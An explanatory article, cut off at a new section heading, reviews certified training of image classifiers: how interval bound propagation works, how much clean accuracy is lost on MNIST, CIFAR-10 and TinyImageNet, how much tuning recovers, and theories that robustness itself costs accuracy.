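# Why certified training lowers clean accuracy, and what architecture and initialisation have to do with it

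## What certified training is and how interval bounds are computed

Certified training trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that a program can afterwards prove that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. With an ordinary network, someone free to adjust every pixel can usually find a change too slight for a person to notice that turns a correct classification into a wrong one. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. For many of the inputs it classifies, a certifiably trained network is mathematically guaranteed to resist all such perturbations up to a stated size. However, it also makes more mistakes on unaltered images. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark that retrains the main methods under the same conditions, reports that accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs falls from 91% to between 48% and 54% at the larger of the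 two usual perturbation sizes. Researchers still disagree about what causes such a large loss.

### The training problem

A classifier takes an image x, computes a score called a logit for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The perturbation radius ε is the most that any input coordinate may change. In a colour photograph, a coordinate is one colour channel of one pixel, so ε = 8/255 lets every channel of every pixel change independently by up to 8 steps on its 0 to 255 scale. The permitted images form a box centred on x. The network is robust at x if the true class has the highest score for every image in that box.

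Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to make a loss small on average. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a true class t and logits y is

L(y, t) = ln(1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − yₜ)), summed over the wrong classes i.

Only the logit differences yᵢ − yₜ matter, and the loss sinks towards zero as the true class pulls ahead of the others. Training for robustness puts the worst loss in the box in place of the loss at x:

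minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), t) over all x′ in the box around x ].

Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and training would have to compute it again for every image in every pass over the data. Training methods therefore estimate it, either from below or from above.

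Adversarial training estimates the maximum loss over the box from below. It usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point in the box, steps in the direction that raises the loss, clips the result back into the box, and repeats. The network then trains on the image where the search ended. Since that image is in the box, its loss cannot exceed the true maximum, but it can be much lower. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example with a handwritten eight. The network still classified the worst image that PGD found, after 200 steps and 10 random restarts, as an eight. Exhaustive search of the same box found an image that the network classified as a two.

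Certified training uses an upper bound on the worst-case loss over the box. It encloses every output the network could produce from the box in a larger, simpler region, and takes the highest loss in that region. If the correct class scores highest everywhere in the region, the network is robust at x, and no attack within the box can succeed. The bound can be too high but never too low, so training also penalises the network for outputs it can never produce.

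Three papers developed this approach. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) enclosed the reachable outputs in a convex region described by linear inequalities, and showed how to bound the worst case over it with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network. Its convolutional classifier of handwritten digits had a provable error below 5.8% against any perturbation of radius 0.1. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) took its regions from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs, and offered several shapes that trade precision against speed. Gowal and colleagues then used the crudest shape, one interval per neuron, and with a careful training schedule cut the best provable error of a single network on CIFAR-10 at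 8/255 from 78.22% to 67.96%. Earlier work had pointed towards tighter relaxations, which need more computation (a relaxation is any simplified outer description of what a layer can output). Researchers have since studied why the loose interval relaxation so often trains better, perhaps because its loss is easier to optimise. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, however, the method of Wong and Kolter's group still did better.

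### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a crude method that computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, one layer at a time, using just two rules.

A linear layer, which includes convolutions, multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Describe the incoming box by its centre c and its radius r, with one entry per neuron. The outgoing box then has

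centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry made positive. The absolute values are there because each input is free to move in whichever direction does most damage. A neuron with weights 3 and −2, whose inputs can each move by 1, can itself move by 5: the first input goes up while the second goes down.

A ReLU, the usual activation function, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. It never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the interval [l, u] gives the output interval [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The new centre is half the sum of these ends, and the new radius is half their difference. Both are then used to compute the next linear layer's bounds.

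Mao, Balauca and Vechev work through the small network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs anywhere in [−1, 1]. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 0 and radius 2, so it lies in [−2, 2]. The ReLU clips this interval to [0, 2], and subtracting it from 2 gives [0, 2] again. IBP therefore proves that y is never negative. The bounds are exact in this example, since inputs of 1 and 1 give y = 0, and inputs of −1 and −1 give y = 2.

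Interval bound propagation (IBP) can give loose bounds when two neurons depend on the same input. Suppose two hidden neurons both compute x, with x in [−1, 1], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but IBP returns [−2, 2] because it keeps a separate interval for each neuron and does not record that the two are always equal.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) gives an example of a robust network that IBP fails to certify. The network has two layers and two inputs in [−1, 1], and it should put every such input in class 1, which requires y₂ − y₁ to stay below zero. The largest value this difference actually takes is −0.3, but IBP computes an upper bound of 0.6. The smallest box around the network's true outputs would have been enough for the proof, but IBP draws a new box after every layer. Each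 box includes points that no input can reach, IBP passes those points through the next layer along with the reachable ones, and the excess compounds with depth.

IBP's advantage is speed. Gowal and colleagues timed the training of a small network on the MNIST digits, using one graphics card. Each pass over the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with the method of Wong and Kolter's group.

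### From bounds to a loss

Certified training computes a loss from the intervals by assuming the worst case for every logit at once. The true class gets its lower bound, every other class gets its upper bound, and putting these scores into the same cross-entropy formula as before gives the certified loss. Gowal and colleagues tighten it a little by folding the subtraction yᵢ − yₜ into the last linear layer and bounding the difference directly, instead of bounding each logit and then subtracting. In the two-class example of Mao and colleagues, the true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^−0.3), about 0.55, while the certified loss is ln(1 + e^0.6), about 1.04. Training would keep changing this network to fix a weakness that is mostly an artefact of the bound.

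*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) splits the upper bound on each logit difference into the centre of its interval and the radius. The centre is close to the difference the network computes at the middle of the input box, so it measures accuracy there. The radius is the allowance for perturbation. Gradient descent can therefore lower the certified loss either by separating the classes better or by changing the weights so that the intervals widen less, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

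Gowal and colleagues do not train on the certified loss alone. Their objective is

κ × clean loss + (1 − κ) × certified loss,

where the clean loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed image. They start with κ = 1 and lower it gradually to 1/2, so the clean loss keeps half the weight to the end. Meanwhile they raise the radius slowly from zero to its target, a phase that goes by the name of ramp-up, and their ablations showed that training needs it. (Epochs spent at radius zero beforehand are the warm-up.) Later practice moved away from the clean term. Several recent set-ups hold κ at 0 throughout, according to Kaulen and colleagues, which leaves the clean loss no role except early in ramp-up, when the box is so small that the two losses nearly coincide. The training radius need not match the test radius either: the best MNIST network that Gowal and colleagues tested at 0.1 had trained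 at 0.2.

### Neuron states and verifiers

The intervals computed for an image place each ReLU neuron in one of three states. A neuron is active if its input interval lies wholly above zero, so that it passes its input on unchanged. It is dead if the interval lies wholly below zero, so that it outputs zero for every permitted perturbation. It is unstable if the interval spans zero, since it may then be on or off. The hidden neuron in y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with its interval of [−2, 2], is unstable. A neuron's state depends on the image, so a neuron that is dead for one image can be active for another.

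The states matter because active and dead neurons behave linearly across the whole box. Wong and Kolter's relaxation describes both exactly and loses precision only at unstable neurons, where it replaces the graph of the ReLU with a triangle around it. In IBP, dead neurons also pass on an interval of width zero. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to narrow the bounds downstream, but a dead neuron gives later layers no information about the image. Networks in this field end up with few unstable neurons, about 1% at the usual radii according to a figure cited by Mao and colleagues. On MNIST at radius 0.1, Mao, Balauca and Vechev sampled random perturbations and found that about a third as many neurons switched state in an IBP-trained network as in one trained with a strong adversarial method.

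A verifier attempts the proof after training. Incomplete verifiers, such as IBP, compute bounds once. They are fast and their proofs are valid, but when they fail to prove robustness, the network may be vulnerable or the bounds may be too loose. Complete verifiers reach an answer for every input if given enough time. The leading ones use branch and bound, which picks an unstable neuron and considers separately the cases where it is on and off. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. If a case yields neither a proof nor a counterexample, the verifier splits another neuron. With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so researchers set a time limit per image, commonly 1,000 seconds, and count any image still undecided as not certified. A shorter limit may be enough, since Kaulen and colleagues cut it to 100 seconds on CIFAR-10 and kept the same set of best trade-offs between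 clean and certified accuracy.

For the IBP-trained networks of Gowal and colleagues, an exact solver barely improves on the IBP bound at large radii. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP alone gave an upper bound of 68.44% on the error, and a solver limited to ten minutes per image lowered it only to 67.96%. At 2/255 the solver helped more, lowering the bound from 55.88% to 49.98%. Training had evidently adapted these networks to the loose IBP bound. Without such training, even a complete verifier fails. Mao, Balauca and Vechev ran one on their adversarially trained networks for 1,000 seconds on each of the first ten test images, and it certified none of the images.

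### Accuracy measures, datasets and the standard network

The experiments use three measures of accuracy. Clean accuracy, which many papers call natural or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that a verifier proves the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Attacked accuracy is the share still classified correctly after the strongest attack tried. The network's true robust accuracy lies between the certified and attacked figures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the IBP-trained network in *CTBENCH* has a clean accuracy of 67.49%, a certified accuracy of 55.99% and an attacked accuracy of 56.10%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.11 percentage points. The PGD-trained network has a certified accuracy of roughly zero and an attacked accuracy of 72.41%, so it may well be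 the more robust of the two, but nobody can prove it.

Nearly all the evidence comes from three collections of small images, each with 10,000 test images. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale training images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, and the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 of the pixel range. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour training photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as aeroplane and frog, with radii of 2/255 and 8/255. TinyImageNet, a cut-down version of ImageNet, has 100,000 training photographs, 64 pixels square, in 200 classes, with a radius of 1/255. The radii are not comparable across datasets. The larger MNIST radius is almost ten times the larger CIFAR-10 radius.

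The network is also nearly always the same one, CNN7. It has five convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, 64 in each of the first two layers and 128 in each of the other three, followed by a linear layer of 512 neurons and a final linear layer with one output per class. A batch normalisation layer before every ReLU rescales the neurons' inputs using averages taken over a batch of images. Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 model, from 2018, had the same sequence of convolutional and linear layers, with 17 million parameters and about 230,000 hidden neurons.

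## How much clean accuracy is lost, and how much of the loss is poor tuning

On CNN7, certified training lowers clean accuracy by between a third of a percentage point and 37 points, depending on the dataset and the radius. The figures below come from *CTBENCH*, for which Mao and colleagues tuned each of six certified methods separately. The table shows two of them: plain IBP, and MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted sum of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. None of the other five methods has higher clean accuracy than MTL-IBP in any setting, so its drops are the smallest in the benchmark.

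| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean (%) | Certified (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 99.50 | – | – |
| MNIST, 0.1 | PGD | 99.47 | about 0 | 98.97 |
| | IBP | 98.87 | 98.26 | 98.27 |
| | MTL-IBP | 99.18 | 98.37 | 98.44 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43 | about 0 | 93.83 |
| | IBP | 98.54 | 93.80 | 94.30 |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74 | 93.90 | 94.55 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 91.27 | – | – |
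| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 |
| | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 47.96 | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78 | about 0 | 33.16 |
| | IBP | 26.77 | 19.82 | 19.84 |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97 | 27.73 | 28.49 |

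On MNIST at radius 0.1, certified training loses almost no clean accuracy. MTL-IBP classifies 99.18% of clean digits correctly, against 99.50% for standard training, and a verifier can prove almost all of those classifications robust. Mao and colleagues interpret this as a case where the network has enough capacity for the task. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP on the same type of network gets only 54.28%, against 91.27% for standard training. Random variation explains little of this gap, since MTL-IBP's clean accuracy over three seeds averages 53.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.49.

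The zeros for PGD are less reliable, since each is based on ten images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran a verifier on another set of adversarially trained CNN7 networks, using the first 500 test images. The verifier certified 1.2% of the images at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

### Splitting the drop

Adversarial training proves nothing, yet it also lowers clean accuracy. The difference between standard training and PGD therefore gives a rough price for robustness without proof, and the difference between PGD and a certified method gives the further price of being able to prove it. In percentage points:

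| Dataset and radius | Standard to PGD | PGD to MTL-IBP | PGD to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.60 | 9.85 | 21.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.56 | 24.43 | 30.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.18 | 10.81 | 20.01 |

At 8/255, MTL-IBP loses 37 points of clean accuracy, of which adversarial training accounts for about 12.6 and certified training for the other 24.4. At 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, adversarial training accounts for only one to three points, while certified training still accounts for around ten.

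This subtraction doesn't explain the gap, because the MTL-IBP and PGD networks were trained and tuned differently. Mao and colleagues started the two kinds of network from differently scaled random weights and used an extra regulariser during ramp-up only for the certified ones. They also tuned the certified methods for certified accuracy, so any gain in clean accuracy was incidental. Each of these differences could account for some of the 24.4 points.

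The PGD network is also an unreliable reference point. *CTBENCH* includes a second adversarial method, EDAC, which at 8/255 has almost the same clean accuracy as PGD (78.95%) and a much higher attacked accuracy (42.48%). De Palma's adversarially trained CNN7 has a clean accuracy of 78.16% and an attacked accuracy of 41.62%. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports one with 73.55% and 41.99%. These three networks have the same design and are about equally robust to attack, but their clean accuracies differ by up to 5.4 points. De Palma and Melis and colleagues each use their adversarially trained network as a teacher for a certified one, which has a lower clean accuracy than its teacher, by 23.0 points for De Palma and 19.9 for Melis and colleagues.

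The part of the loss that comes from adversarial training varies even more outside CNN7. The robust CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of adversarially trained models with ordinary ones, have clean accuracies between 82% and 94% at 8/255. They still lose substantial clean accuracy compared with ordinary models of matching architecture, but the loss is clearly not fixed at 12.6 points.

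At 8/255, the extra loss in clean accuracy brings a proof of robustness but hardly any gain in measured robustness. Accuracy under attack is 36.02% for MTL-IBP and 35.93% for PGD, and about six points higher than both for EDAC. The adversarially trained networks could be less robust than measured, but nobody has shown that they are.

By the same figures, the PGD network classifies 42.8% of the test images correctly when they are clean but wrongly under attack, compared with 18.3% for MTL-IBP. The difference of 24.5 points is nearly all of the certified part of the drop. This suggests that the images certified training loses are mostly ones that adversarial training classifies correctly only when they are clean, although these are totals and the two networks need not be robust on the same images. At 2/255 the trade-off is worse, because MTL-IBP's accuracy under attack is also 4.7 points lower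 than PGD's.

### Faulty code and weak baselines

Part of the reported loss might come from how researchers ran their experiments. When comparing certified training methods, they have often copied rival methods' scores from earlier papers, even where the verifier or time limit differed. Mao and colleagues also found two faults in how the code behind the published results handled batch normalisation.

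Batch normalisation uses statistics computed over a batch, so what the network computes depends partly on which images are in the batch. One fault was that the code split large batches into pieces to save memory and normalised each piece with its own statistics, which are noisier than those of the full batch. The other fault was that the statistics changed partway through a single training step. The attack and the robust loss used long-run averages, while the clean loss used the current batch. The two losses therefore came from slightly different networks, so the affected code could not train on a mixture of them and had to leave out the clean loss.

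Mao and colleagues fixed both faults. They could then give the clean loss some weight, which at small radii raised both clean and certified accuracy by what they call a large margin. They also found that many published settings overfitted the training images, and searched for a strength of L1 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) that would prevent this.

They could not separate the effect of the repairs from that of the tuning in general, because the repaired code allows settings that the old code did not. In one case, IBP on MNIST at 0.3, nearly all of the gain came from tuning. The published certified accuracy was 93.1%, the same settings in the new code gave 93.18%, and further tuning gave 93.8%. A test on a smaller, five-layer network suggests that the code mattered more for IBP, whose clean accuracy was 98.19% in the new code and 93.16% in an older one with the same settings.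 For MTL-IBP, the two codes differed by only 0.02 points. Mao and colleagues had chosen those settings in their own code, which may have favoured it.

The repairs mainly raised certified accuracy. At 2/255, five of the six methods have lower clean accuracy in *CTBENCH* than in the earlier literature, presumably because certified accuracy was the target. MTL-IBP's is 1.3 points lower. At 8/255, no method gains more than two points of clean accuracy. Showing that poor tuning explains much of the lost clean accuracy would require a search that also rewards clean accuracy.

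### Searching the whole trade-off curve

Kaulen and colleagues ran such a search. Most settings that raise certified accuracy lower clean accuracy, so they argue that readers learn little from a single score per method. They looked instead for each method's whole trade-off curve, or Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network found in the search does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

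Their optimiser fitted a statistical model to the results so far, then chose the settings it predicted would improve the curve most. It varied a dozen or more settings at once, including the learning rate, the training radius, the length of warm-up and the weight on the clean loss. They ran it three times per benchmark, with 100 trials in each run. Fast incomplete verifiers scored the trials, and a complete verifier then checked networks from the resulting curve.

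The older methods were badly under-tuned. CROWN-IBP, which tightens the IBP bound at the output with a linear relaxation, gained nearly 6 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 over the best published result. The gain over *CTBENCH* is larger, with one network reaching 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy, compared with 67.60% and 57.11% in the benchmark. Some of this gain may not come from tuning, since Kaulen and colleagues left out a time-saving shortcut that the benchmark's version of CROWN-IBP uses. Plain IBP's clean accuracy at 8/255 rose from 48.51% to 50.98% with no loss of certified accuracy.

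Much of the improvement for these two methods came from giving more weight to the loss on clean images. This weight, κ, was among the most important settings in every scenario. The IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list at 8/255 all start ramp-up with κ at about 0.7 or higher, whereas recent practice had been to set it to zero.

The code does not seem to be responsible. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published settings for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP in their own library, clean accuracy came within about a point of the original figures. (SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the permitted one.) They also kept to older conventions for batch-normalisation statistics rather than adopting those of *CTBENCH*, and doubt that the choice matters much. They still matched or beat the benchmark's clean accuracy almost everywhere, so I don't expect the batch-normalisation faults to explain much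 of the lost accuracy.

At 8/255, the best-balanced MTL-IBP network found by the search has 54.18% clean and 35.27% certified accuracy, practically the same as before. All four methods tested contribute networks to the combined curve, and the two older ones, IBP and CROWN-IBP, supply the best networks where clean accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at this radius has improved only marginally since IBP training began.

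A user who cares more about clean accuracy can gain some by accepting lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, one IBP network reaches 62.20% clean accuracy, 11 points more than the better-certified IBP network above, but its certified accuracy is 28.33%, 7 points lower. Its clean accuracy is still 16.5 points below PGD's.

### Tuning on the test set

Some of the gains from tuning are probably illusory. Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their score on the test images, then report results on those same images. With hundreds of trials, some settings will score well by luck. De Palma tuned this way, citing earlier practice. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, to keep their results comparable with the literature.

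To see how much it mattered, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The resulting curves on the test set were strictly worse for all four methods at 2/255, and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these networks generalise, though they show the gap only in plots, without giving a figure. Setting images aside may itself have lowered accuracy, if it left the networks fewer to train on.

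Luck with the random seed adds to the problem, because each trial trained only one network. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three seeds, some no longer belonged on the curve. They treat differences of up to half a point as noise.

Tuning on the test set inflates the published clean accuracy of certified networks, so it does not explain their accuracy loss. The measured loss would be larger if the test set had been kept out of tuning. The comparison with PGD may be less distorted, to the extent that the adversarial baselines were also tuned on the test set.

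### How many points remain

Two papers from 2026 improve on tuning alone by changing the training method. De Palma's CC-Dist adds a term that pulls the certified network's internal features towards those of its adversarially trained teacher. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the certified network's output probabilities on an attacked image to match the teacher's on the clean image. In published results, AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy (65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255), but CC-Dist keeps more clean accuracy.

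The next table compares clean accuracies, with certified accuracy in brackets. For the wider search by Kaulen and colleagues, it shows the network with the highest clean accuracy among those they list whose certified accuracy is within half a point of MTL-IBP's original figure. In all three rows, that network was trained with SABR.

| Dataset and radius | MTL-IBP before | After wider search | CC-Dist | PGD |
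|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 (64.41) | 81.96 (64.11) | 81.59 (64.43) | 88.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 (35.41) | 54.93 (34.96) | 55.18 (35.05) | 78.71 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 (27.73) | 42.10 (27.42) | 43.86 (27.61) | 46.78 |

At 2/255, the wider search recovers about 3 of the 10 points that separated certified training from PGD, leaving a gap of 6.7. On TinyImageNet it recovers about 6 of 11 points and leaves 4.7, which CC-Dist cuts to 2.9. The true gaps may be larger, since the PGD networks did not get a 300-trial search of their own. The loss can be large even at a small radius. On a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with 64×64 images, De Palma's certified network has 28.17% clean accuracy at 1/255, while its teacher has 40.30%.

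At 8/255, tuning recovers less than one point of the 24.4-point gap, and CC-Dist recovers barely more. The best of these certified networks is still about 23.5 points below PGD training in clean accuracy and about 36 points below standard training.

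## The view that robustness itself costs accuracy

Certified networks may lose accuracy because they are robust. An image contains many patterns that help to predict its class, and some are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. A robust classifier has to ignore these faint patterns, so it loses any accuracy that an ordinary classifier gains from them. If this is right, the loss comes from the data, and neither better training nor tighter bounds will recover it. The explanation has been proved for an artificial dataset, and papers on adversarial training still routinely cite it, for example *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026).

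### A problem in which the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

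With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.87% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does better with the weak features than with the strong one.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06, cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, because that feature is +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class. Their average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time.

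A better classifier would not avoid this trade-off. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features come from the −1 distribution. Without an attacker, its label is −1, and its strong feature is among the 5% that are wrong. With an attacker, such an input can also have the label +1, because the strong feature is right and the attacker has shifted the weak ones. The two kinds of input have the same distribution but opposite labels, so no classifier can distinguish them.

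Suppose a classifier follows the weak features with probability q when they conflict with the strong one, and is always right on clean inputs when they agree. Then

clean accuracy = 0.95 + 0.05q, and

attacked accuracy = 0.95(1 − q).

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with clean error at most δ has robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of at most δp/(1 − p). Here p is 0.95, so each point of clean accuracy above 95% lowers the maximum robust accuracy by 19 points. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. The limit holds regardless of the training method or the amount of data. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature and scores 95% on both measures, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points in this example.

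Real images show some of the same behaviour. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while adversarial training gave them none. They also varied the number of training images. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it with the full datasets. This counts against the view that robust networks only need more data, although even the full datasets are finite.

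### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under the worst permitted perturbation into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a change within the perturbation radius can push across its decision boundary.

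"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the conflict with a line from 0 to 1, divided into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero, but every point is close enough to the other class for an attacker to move it across, so the boundary error is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error. The robust error is the sum of the two, so the constant classifier does better, with 50% against 100%.

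Their training method, TRADES, follows the same split by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss. The penalty measures how far the network's output can move from its output at the clean image when the image is changed slightly. A weight on the penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. In the example of the line, a small weight leads towards the perfect classifier and a large one towards the constant answer.

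The split holds for every classifier, so it doesn't show that a trade-off is unavoidable. Both errors can be zero if the classes lie far enough apart.

### Classes in image datasets do lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any single coordinate, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can turn two images into the same image only if the distance between them is at most twice the perturbation radius. The table gives the smallest distance between any two images of different classes.

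| Dataset | Twice the radius | Between training images | From test to training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

For the last two datasets, they first removed a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54/255 in at least one pixel value, and perturbing both images by 8/255 reduces that difference by at most 16/255. On MNIST, the minimum difference is 0.737, which is more than twice even the larger perturbation radius of 0.3.

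Yang and colleagues then prove that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least 2r apart. This classifier picks the class nearest to the input. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation smaller than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image's own class remains the nearest. The theorem does not apply to the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

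The theorem assumes that the classifier knows every image a class could contain. A real network trains on only a sample, and a new photograph of a frog may be far from every frog in that sample. Separation is also a weak condition. If no two images in a dataset were within twice the radius of each other, the classes would be separated even if the labels were random, and no network can learn to predict random labels for new images. The measured distances therefore rule out one reason for a trade-off, that images of different classes in these datasets are too close together, but they don't show that a network can learn the robust classifier from 50,000 examples.

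Yang and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was both accurate and robust on the training set, where it correctly classified 99.8% of clean images and about 93% of attacked ones. On test images the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%, while an ordinary network had 93.8% clean accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 85.6% to 86.4% and its accuracy under attack from 46.6% to 49.0%. Dropout helped more on SVHN, where it brought one robust method to 95.2% clean accuracy, against 96.7% for ordinary training.

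The trade-off is also conditional in more recent theory. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, study two-class problems with no limit on the classifier's complexity. They prove that the robust classifier's decision boundary lies within a distance of order √ε of the most accurate classifier's boundary, or of order ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is regular enough. Converting this distance into a number of misclassified images would require knowing how many images lie between the two boundaries. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates perturbations that change an input's true class from those that do not. The usual measure of robustness keeps the original label in both cases, so it penalises a classifier for correctly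 predicting the new class. The distances in the table suggest that this rarely matters at the usual radii.

### A proposed ceiling on certified accuracy

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that real classes overlap and that requiring robustness makes the overlap worse, because every point in the box around an image must get that image's label. They measure overlap by the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero if the same input can belong to more than one class. To model robustness, they blur each class by averaging its distribution over the box. A classifier that is right everywhere in the box is also right on average, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy of the best classifier for the blurred classes. Zhang and Sun prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error.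 On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, blurring raised it from 8.54% to 9.24%.

Zhang and Sun then computed a stricter limit, which also excludes inputs too near the boundary between the blurred classes. Under this limit, the maximum certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is 67.49%. The highest result they cite for existing methods is 62.84%, so by that comparison certified training was already close to the limit.

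There are several reasons to doubt this number. Nobody knows the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, so Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each known image and adds the bumps up. If the bumps are wide enough, they overlap even when the images do not, so the ceiling depends on their width. Zhang and Sun answer the separation argument by saying that photographs lose information and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. But the same ambiguity should limit ordinary classifiers, and *VanillaBench* reports a median clean accuracy of 99.44% for the ten best.

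The formula for the stricter limit also appears to count the perturbation twice. It blurs the classes once, then requires robustness around the blurred inputs as well as the original ones. If one class is at 0 and the other at 2.2, with a perturbation radius of 1, a threshold at 1.1 classifies every permitted input correctly, yet the formula gives an unavoidable error of 40%.

Adversarially trained networks seem to exceed the ceiling, which is supposed to hold for any classifier. The PGD network of Mao and colleagues has 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 82.62% for a larger network trained on a range of radii, with 94.19% clean accuracy. The ceiling can hold only if the attacks on this larger network missed a successful perturbation for at least 15% of the test images. Even if the ceiling on certified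 accuracy is correct, it does not explain why clean accuracy falls.

A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), finds that the limit is looser for classifiers that need to resist only most perturbations. Their limit corresponds to the one for full robustness in a much smaller box.

### Images that no certified network handles

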